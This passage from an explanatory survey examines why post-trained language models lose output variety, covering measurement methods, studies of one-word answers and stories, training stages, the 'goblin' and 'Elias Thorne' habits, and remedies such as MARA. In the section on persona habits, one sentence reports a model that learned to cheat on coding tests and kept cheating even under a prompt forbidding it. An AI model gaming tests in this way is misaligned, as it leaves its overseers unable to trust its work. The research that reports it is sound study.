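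No single explanation accounts for all the evidence. In the experiment with 1 and 2, an automatic check supplied the rewards, so neither the majority view among raters nor their taste for typical text can have caused the collapse. Drift during training could have caused it, but drift depends on the model learning from its own samples. It therefore doesn't explain why DPO, which uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, also narrows output, according to Slocum and colleagues and research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

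Majority amplification, typicality bias and drift could all operate at once in ordinary RLHF. Repeating the training with the same reward model but different random seeds would help separate them. The same answer should win every time under majority amplification or typicality bias, whereas drift should sometimes change the winner when two answers start out nearly level.

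## How much variety language models lose, and at which training stage

The formulas for preference training predict that a tuned model will favour a few answers. To measure how much variety real models lose, researchers first have to define what counts as a different answer, and their definitions vary.

### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, the collision probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Its inverse, 1.92, is the effective number of answers, meaning that 1.92 equally likely answers would match just as often. Entropy, the average of −log₂(probability), is 0.97 bits for the same model, which gives an effective number of 2^0.97, or 1.96. The two measures differ more when there are many rare answers. If one answer has a share of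 80% and twenty others have 1% each, the effective number is 1.6 by collisions and 3.0 by entropy.

Longer texts almost never match exactly, so researchers compare their wording or their meaning. To compare wording, they count the different short phrases in a set of answers. To compare meaning, they use a second network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. The similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

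Post-training can make a model's stories more varied in wording but more alike in content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a base model with stories from a post-trained version of it. The score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Sameness within one model is also separate from sameness across models. If ten models each repeat a different word, each model has no variety, but the group produces ten words. If all ten models draw from the same ten words, each has some variety, but consulting a second model adds no word that the first couldn't produce.

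### Early reports

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to questions where the base model's answers varied widely. Janus blamed RLHF, and this became the best-known early case of collapse attributed to RLHF. Janus later added a correction, because OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on examples written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored highly.

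Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. RLHF reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. It made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

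### The one-word census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, which avoided the problem of comparing texts. The 96 prompts included "Name a tree", "Name a tool" and "Pick a word". Each of the 105 models received each prompt eight times, in separate conversations and usually at a requested temperature of 1.

Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. One answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and the median share for the top answer was 58%. When models could pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the favourite also tended to agree with each other. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

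For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded the first example people thought of. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of those categories.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |

The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have varied more, widening the gap. Countries were one of the two exceptions because 66% of the students named the United States, while the models, which have no home country, mostly spread their answers over others.

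The top answer was the most frequent word in written English, out of those the models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in text than "carrot", but models almost never named it as a vegetable. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to how often the words appear in text, the top answers would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%. But overall frequency is only a rough guide to what a base model learns, because it counts every mention of potatoes, not just those that present them as a typical vegetable.

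Models differ in how conventional their answers are. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how improbable its answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30. The main assistants from the large laboratories were the most conventional, and the most unusual were lightly tuned models and those tuned to play a persona.

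Two DeepSeek models show how much training after the base model can matter. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Some of the conformity comes from how companies serve their models. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

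### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

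Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, whatever ideas they contain. This alone makes them more similar than answers to unrelated prompts, for which Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sorted some of the original answers by idea and compared those that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess similarity is therefore real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a guide to the scale.

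The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw one large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90% of them, weaving in 3%, and many other images in the rest. Because one image dominates, the answers are arguably more alike than two clusters would suggest.

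People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses. The census is therefore better evidence that models vary less than people, although it covers only one-word answers.

### Describing a distribution but not sampling from it

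For some requests, the correct amount of variety is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose between options with stated probabilities, and repeated each request 200 times in separate calls. With 70% for A and 30% for B, it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, its choice switched to B, so it had evidently used the numbers, but it returned the more likely option instead of drawing at random. Across seven such tasks, more than 94% of calls gave the same option.

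GPT-4o was no better at inventing its own random numbers. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52%. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. On some tasks, the favoured option's raw score was more than 14 points above the next, which gives it odds of over a million to one. Temperature divides these scores, so turning a 14-point lead into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

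Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Always choosing A when the target is 70/30 gives an error of 0.30. Across five tasks, repeated sampling had an average error of at least 0.43, whatever instructions they added. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, the error was 0.03, but this is a weak test of knowledge because the prompt already contained the percentages. In a harder test, the model had to estimate how people had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Describing the distribution gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for asking the model to answer as 100 different people.

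Base models were also unreliable samplers, but their average error was only about 0.20 in three model families, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. Post-training for one of these families, Mistral 7B, did not include RLHF, as publicly described. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code but no instruction tuning did about as well as its base model. The additional error therefore comes from instruction tuning rather than from additional training in general.

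### Which stage removes the variety

Researchers have measured variety after each of the usual post-training stages and reached different conclusions. These stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training such as DPO, and reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the loss of variety to DPO. Liu asked models each question ten times and counted how often all ten answers fell into one group of similar texts. For Zephyr, a chatbot built on Mistral 7B, this happened on 1.5% of questions after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Parikh's census suggests that SFT is responsible instead, while Jang and colleagues found that sampling got worse at every stage.

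| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with one group of answers (Liu) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |
| OLMo 3.1 32B: entropy of one-word answers, in bits (Parikh) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo-2: error when sampling (Jang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think: variety of meaning, as a share of the base model's (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
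| Olmo 3 7B Instruct: the same measure | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The studies disagree partly because they measure variety differently. Liu's measure counts a loss only when all ten answers agree. If a model's most common answer has a share of 20%, the chance of getting it ten times in a row is practically zero. At 60% the chance is still only 0.6%, but at 80% it is 11%. So if SFT raised the share from 20% to 60% and DPO raised it from 60% to 80%, Liu's measure would attribute nearly all the loss to DPO, even though SFT raised the share twice as much. The result also depends on how answers are grouped. In Liu's main test, 40% of questions had a single group of answers when grouped by shared word pairs, and 79% when grouped by embeddings.

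The threshold is not the whole explanation, however. Liu also measured the average entropy per token, which uses no threshold, and it fell by 0.12 at SFT and 0.28 at DPO (in natural-log units).

The census, by contrast, may exaggerate the effect of SFT, because a base model often continues a prompt without answering it, and these continuations count as variety. Parikh therefore also checked how the base models ranked the census's most common answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the favourite's average share of the probability among these answers from 44% to 58%. By this measure, SFT still narrows the model's output, but less than the fall in entropy suggests.

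The studies also tested different models, but Liu and Parikh both included Tülu 3 8B, and their results for it largely agree. Liu found that the answers formed a single group on only 0.5% of questions after DPO and RL, and in the census the entropy fell only from 2.93 to 2.88 bits at DPO. DPO seems to have noticeably narrowed the range of Zephyr's answers but hardly changed Tülu's.

### How the training data change the result

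Karouzos and colleagues compared two models, Think and Instruct, that came from the same base model and went through the same three training stages with different data. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks. The Think model's SFT data consisted of worked solutions from two other models, and SFT removed 62% of the variety in meaning. DPO removed only another 4 percentage points, perhaps because there was little left. The Instruct model, whose SFT data came from more sources, kept more variety after SFT and then lost 23 percentage points at DPO.

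Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so this second round of SFT raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the data, because the two models also differ in starting point and answer format. Format alone is an unlikely cause, since making the Think model answer without reasoning first didn't restore the variety.

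SFT can increase variety because its maximum-likelihood objective pushes a model to reproduce the variety of its examples. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with human data. They divided the collision probability of each of four small instruction-tuned models by that of people, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more uniform than people and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared program structure, both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied, with a lowest ratio of 0.74. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, and after about 3,000 survey examples every median was within 10% of 1. Smaller datasets sometimes moved the ratios further from 1. One Qwen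 model's ratio on an American survey started close to 1 and rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. Since SFT minimises this divergence, enough human data should bring the model's variety close to that of people. However, a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model gives each answer as often as people do. If people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a model does the reverse, both have a collision probability of 0.52.

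### Revealing favourites and adding new ones

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT mostly reveals favourites that the base model already had. Their first piece of evidence is that answers to most prompts in four models had an average similarity above 0.7 after SFT, and later stages raised it only slightly. But Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas, so this figure alone doesn't show that the ideas had converged.

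In a second experiment, which counted the ideas themselves, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them on the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it compared the topic to food, such as time to a sandwich, the model never adopted the comparison.

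Fortier and colleagues overstate their conclusion that SFT can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. In their own results, the model learned an implausible metaphor for time once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. SFT may also have introduced "serendipity" as a favourite. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never chose the word in 199 valid answers, but it was the top choice after SFT, at 14%, and became rarer again after DPO and RL. Parikh found that the SFT data included a simulated tool for generating random words, which returned "serendipity" most often, but this is only a correlation.

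### When a model can no longer give the other answer

The studies so far mostly measured what models do when the prompt leaves the choice open. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, also tested whether models could still give the less common answer on request. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each reflecting one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They then trained models to prefer one side and tested them throughout training.

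The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. At first, the models could still follow an instruction to answer from the other side, but this ability, called steerability, declined with more training, even on topics that the training data had left out. SFT, DPO and RLHF all caused both effects, and for DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty increased the loss of steerability.

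A model that fails to follow such an instruction might be unable to identify the option that fits the requested view, or it might identify the option but not choose it. To separate the two, the researchers asked the models to identify the option that matched each view. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models could not do this. Further training on identification alone restored much of the steerability and mostly left the new default in place. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words, though that ability later declined too.

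These experiments show that a narrow default and the inability to depart from it are separate problems, and that the narrow default appears earlier. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the results don't show how much steerability ordinary assistants have lost.

### Lost errors and useful sameness

Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues' base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. To find out how much of the lost variety was errors, the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only.

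| Task | Share of the lost variety that remained lost among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the measured loss of variety came from removing errors, while on IFEval most of it was real narrowing. The measure may understate the real narrowing on HumanEval, because it was designed for ordinary text and can miss differences between programs. A comparison of program structure found that the Think model's correct solutions were quite similar.

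Users often want consistent answers. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water or a working program gains nothing from a different answer each time. Even in creative writing, a reader who sees only one story may be better off with a model that produces less variety. The stories from both post-trained models had 63% less variety in meaning than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

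Low variety is a problem even when a question has only one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the majority answer. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4, although the Think model had much less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, majority voting made every model less accurate because the models kept repeating the misconception. Repeated sampling also helps users detect uncertainty, since a model that is guessing tends to give contradictory answers. On the questions where Liu's model gave ten similar answers, this method distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

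## Two writing habits traced to their source in training

Comparing training stages shows roughly when a model's output narrows, but not why the model favors a specific word. In 2026, OpenAI and a pair of researchers at Cornell University each tried to trace a specific writing habit to its cause. OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training runs, while the Cornell researchers relied on the published training data of one open model.

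### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add them to the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

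The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found most of them in responses that used ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this option, which told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

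The instruction explains part of this, since goblins suit a playful style. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but when the KL coefficient is small, even a slight difference in reward can make an answer much more common.

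Outsiders had struggled to guess the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post written just before OpenAI's explanation, collected theories ranging from raters who liked goblins to heavy training on programming problems. Its author asked five GPT-5 models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and only two answers mentioned goblins. The author took this and similar tests as evidence against RLHF as the cause. The tests probably missed the habit because they used short, direct questions, while the habit mostly showed up in metaphors and under a particular personality.

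### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instruction to responses without it.

Reusing the model's outputs could then strengthen the habit. Developers often use answers that a model generated during reinforcement learning as examples for SFT. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning on them directly teaches the model to mention goblins, whether or not the reward still applies. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

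In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a habit spreads beyond the prompt it was trained under. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others. After training under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under others.

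The second result seems to make transfer from a personality like Nerdy less likely. But when a model had first learned to say "goblin" without any system prompt, later training under a specific prompt raised the rate about equally across prompts. This fits OpenAI's account if the reused answers entered the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy instruction, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with examples, not a reward, but habits learned from a reward can apparently spread too. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model learned to cheat on coding tests under one prompt and then cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers under all four prompts tested, including one that forbade cheating.

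OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

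Zhao and colleagues tried to confine a habit to its training prompt instead of removing it. They added a forward KL penalty for any change in the model's behavior without a system prompt. Llama's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Chatbots also reuse certain characters in their stories. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) describes how the software engineer Daniel May noticed one of them. Depending on the chatbot, Thorne is a clockmaker, a lighthouse keeper or a librarian. People weren't searching Google for "Elias Thorne" until late 2025, and searches spiked in early 2026. Thorne now also appears in self-published books and on YouTube.

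Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories, using requests as plain as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words they identified appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The table shows how often four of the 11 words occurred per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking | Published novels |
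|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 3 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 4 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 6 |

Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models, but the names vary more from model to model than the lighthouse does. Gemini tends to use Elias, GPT Mara and OLMo Elara, while Claude seldom uses any of the three.

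The words are rare in novels and about as rare in amateur stories on Reddit. Hamilton and Mimno looked for another source in the training data of OLMo 3, which the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. The words were also rare in the web text used to train the base model. They were more common in the post-training data, but only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories, about 4%, included any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

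The 3,053 figure probably overstates the number of relevant examples. The 11 words include "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so a story about a baker counts even without an Elias or a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred stories in the DPO data, although DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected stories contained the same words just as often, DPO would not have directly trained the model to favour them.

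Hamilton and Mimno acknowledge that imitation alone can't explain the habit. "Elara" appears about 60 times as often in OLMo's own stories as in the stories in its post-training data, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. They suggest, but haven't tested, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are both common in the data, and towards the blandest stories that remain.

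The formula for preference training shows that such a large jump is at least possible. If a model started by using one of the 11 words in 4% of its stories and ended at 88%, the odds would have risen about 176-fold. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, a reward advantage of only about 0.05 would produce this rise in an ideally tuned model.

None of this explains why models from different companies produce the same lighthouse. Hamilton told 404 Media that model development is "like a big family tree", because developers train on text generated by other companies' models. A habit that started in one model could have spread to the rest this way, but OLMo's data alone isn't enough to determine whether it did.

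### What replaces a banned name

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examined names in 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given images or words, so the task was less open than "Write a story". Even so, more than a fifth of the named characters in a typical model's stories had the same name.

These favourites don't simply reflect how popular the names are in real life. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common in the official name records. The exception was French, where Léo led both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and only 0.7% of births.

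When the researchers told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, other names took their place. Google's Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock. A version of Gemma fine-tuned to avoid overused phrases switched to Fitzwilliam, so training against a list of words can have the same effect as a ban in the prompt. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

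But the new favourites were much less dominant than the old ones. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6% on average, so the ban removed most of the repetition and moved only some of it to new names. The main drawback was that the names became less natural. The share found in official records fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. The ban backfired for Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters but now did so much more often, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

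A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was small enough to be due to chance.

### How convincing the explanations are

The goblin explanation is the stronger of the two, because OpenAI linked a particular reward to particular words. A general rise in the popularity of goblins wouldn't have concentrated mentions of them in one personality, and the Nerdy instruction alone can't explain why they became more common in answers generated without it. But OpenAI hasn't reported retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions disappear. Its comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin", since answers that use it may be more playful in other ways.

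*Not X, but When* (2026), a study of an overused Mandarin construction, deals with this second problem by having reward models score each answer against a minimally edited version of it. For goblins, one could change only the word "goblin" to "bug" in "a little goblin in your code." Any difference in the score would then come from the word itself.

Hamilton and Mimno's evidence is stronger for ruling out causes than for establishing one. They show convincingly that OLMo didn't get its habit by copying the word frequencies of novels, web text or post-training stories. *Character-Name Concentration* overstates their work by calling it "an end-to-end attribution". To show that the 3,053 stories caused the habit, someone would have to retrain OLMo without them. A first step requiring less compute would be to generate stories with the base model and with the model after each stage of post-training,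 to see when Elara and the lighthouse become common.

Researchers with less access to the training process can conclude even less about a habit's source. Juzek and Ward investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), they found no evidence that the raw training data, architecture or sampling method was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF, but they left the question open.

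### How selection can enlarge a small preference

OpenAI didn't measure how much the reuse of outputs contributed to the spread of goblins. Theory and simulations can show how quickly such a loop could work in principle, though the results below don't come from ChatGPT or OLMo.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a model that generates many candidates, from which a judge picks winners according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model trains only on the winners and reproduces their distribution exactly. Each round then multiplies an output's probability by e^reward and rescales the total to one. After t rounds, the probability is proportional to

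start(y) × e^(t × R(y)).

This is the formula for the ideal result of preference training with a KL coefficient of β = 1/t, so repeating a mild selection has the same effect as lowering β. Suppose answers containing a certain word start at 1% of the output and earn a slightly higher reward than the others.

| Rounds | Reward higher by 0.1 | Reward higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 60% |
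| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 60% | practically 100% |

An advantage of 0.1 hardly matters over five rounds, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are only a few releases apart. If the reward for goblins was that small, selection between releases can't have amplified the preference much by itself, although reinforcement learning within each release could have amplified it much faster.

The outcome also depends on whether every round applies the same preference. With a single fixed reward, the lower-scoring kind of output disappears. Falahati and colleagues prove that the model can keep both kinds if each selection uses one of two competing rewards at random. When each reward strongly favours its own kind, that kind's final share approaches the frequency with which the judge uses the reward. For example, if one reward decides 60% of the selections, the kind it favours ends up as about 60% of the output.

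Keeping old data doesn't necessarily prevent the loss. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a bell curve repeatedly fitted to all the data collected so far, including the original data. If each round adds 200 random samples from the latest curve, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value, but if each round adds only the samples closest to some target, the variance shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

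Their experiments with image generators had mixed results. In each of ten rounds, they kept a quarter of the generated images, chosen either at random or for being closest to the average of a skewed set of real images. Choosing the closest images lowered recall, a measure of variety, from 0.48 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On two other collections, it gave higher recall than random choice did.

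These analyses assume that the judges' tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences gradually shift towards whatever the system shows them. The model's habits then also change the standard people use to select its next training data.

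## Ways to restore variety in language model output

Each explanation for narrow output suggests its own remedy. If the training target is too narrow, developers can change it. If common answers become even more common during training, developers can remove their advantage. If the model can still produce the missing answers, a different prompt may be enough. When a remedy works, that is some evidence for the explanation behind it, although several of these remedies would help whatever the cause.

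### Why temperature isn't enough

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which requires no training. A temperature of t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results, so a high temperature makes rare tokens more likely whether they are good or bad.

Suppose a tuned model gives one good token, A, a probability of 99.89% and an equally good token, B, only 0.01%. Another 1,000 tokens, all nonsense in this context, share the remaining 0.1%.

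| Temperature | A | B | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.89% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.4% | 91% |

B never gets much above 0.5% at any temperature. Errors also accumulate, because the model draws a new token at every step. If every position looked like this one, a 20-token sentence at a temperature of 1.5 would have an 85% chance of containing some nonsense.

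Operators can exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, but this helps only if the cutoff keeps B and removes the nonsense. Min-p sampling, a common rule, drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 10%, it would drop B at every temperature in the table.

Slocum and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At the default temperature, the model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words. Users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Gacha Decoding*.

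### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards so that the ideal tuned model gives every good answer the same probability. It works as follows:

1. The model generates a batch of answers, and a checker or reward model scores them.
2. Answers that score at least a threshold, τ, count as good. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, any threshold between the two will do. With a reward model, developers can use a high percentile of the batch's scores.
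3. The good answer with the highest probability under the starting model becomes the anchor, z.
4. Each good answer y gets a new reward, R(z) + β × log[start(z) / start(y)]. The other answers keep their old rewards.
5. Training continues as usual with these rewards.

The adjustment gives rarer answers a larger bonus, which exactly offsets their lower starting probability. Putting the new reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

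start(y) × e^(R(z)/β) × start(z) / start(y) = start(z) × e^(R(z)/β),

before rescaling. The right side doesn't depend on y, so it is the same for all good answers.

In the earlier example, the starting model gave correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% and wrong answers 50%. A is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. With β = 0.1, B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log(1.5), or about 1.04. This small bonus changes the ideal mix of correct answers from 60/40 to 50/50.

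GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on picking 1 or 2 at random. Many runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often, whereas ordinary training had nearly always ended with only one. This shows that changing the target can preserve variety in practice, but not that the ordinary target caused the collapse, since that target would have kept the starting odds.

Training Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user requests gave less clear results. The table compares MARA with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO.

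| Model | Distinct answers | Difference in meaning | Score from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's lead could be due to chance. Neither version increased the average difference in meaning.

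MARA was also added to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing drug molecules. With MARA, REINVENT found about 4% more molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds and 11–12% more above the higher one, but the molecules didn't cover a clearly wider range of chemical structures.

An even target also has drawbacks. An answer that barely passes the threshold gets the same probability as an excellent one. The target also doesn't account for how probable each good answer was under the starting model, so a strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly would be as likely as a sensible one. And because the probability is spread evenly over texts rather than ideas, an idea that can be worded in many ways gets a larger share.

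### Soft preference learning

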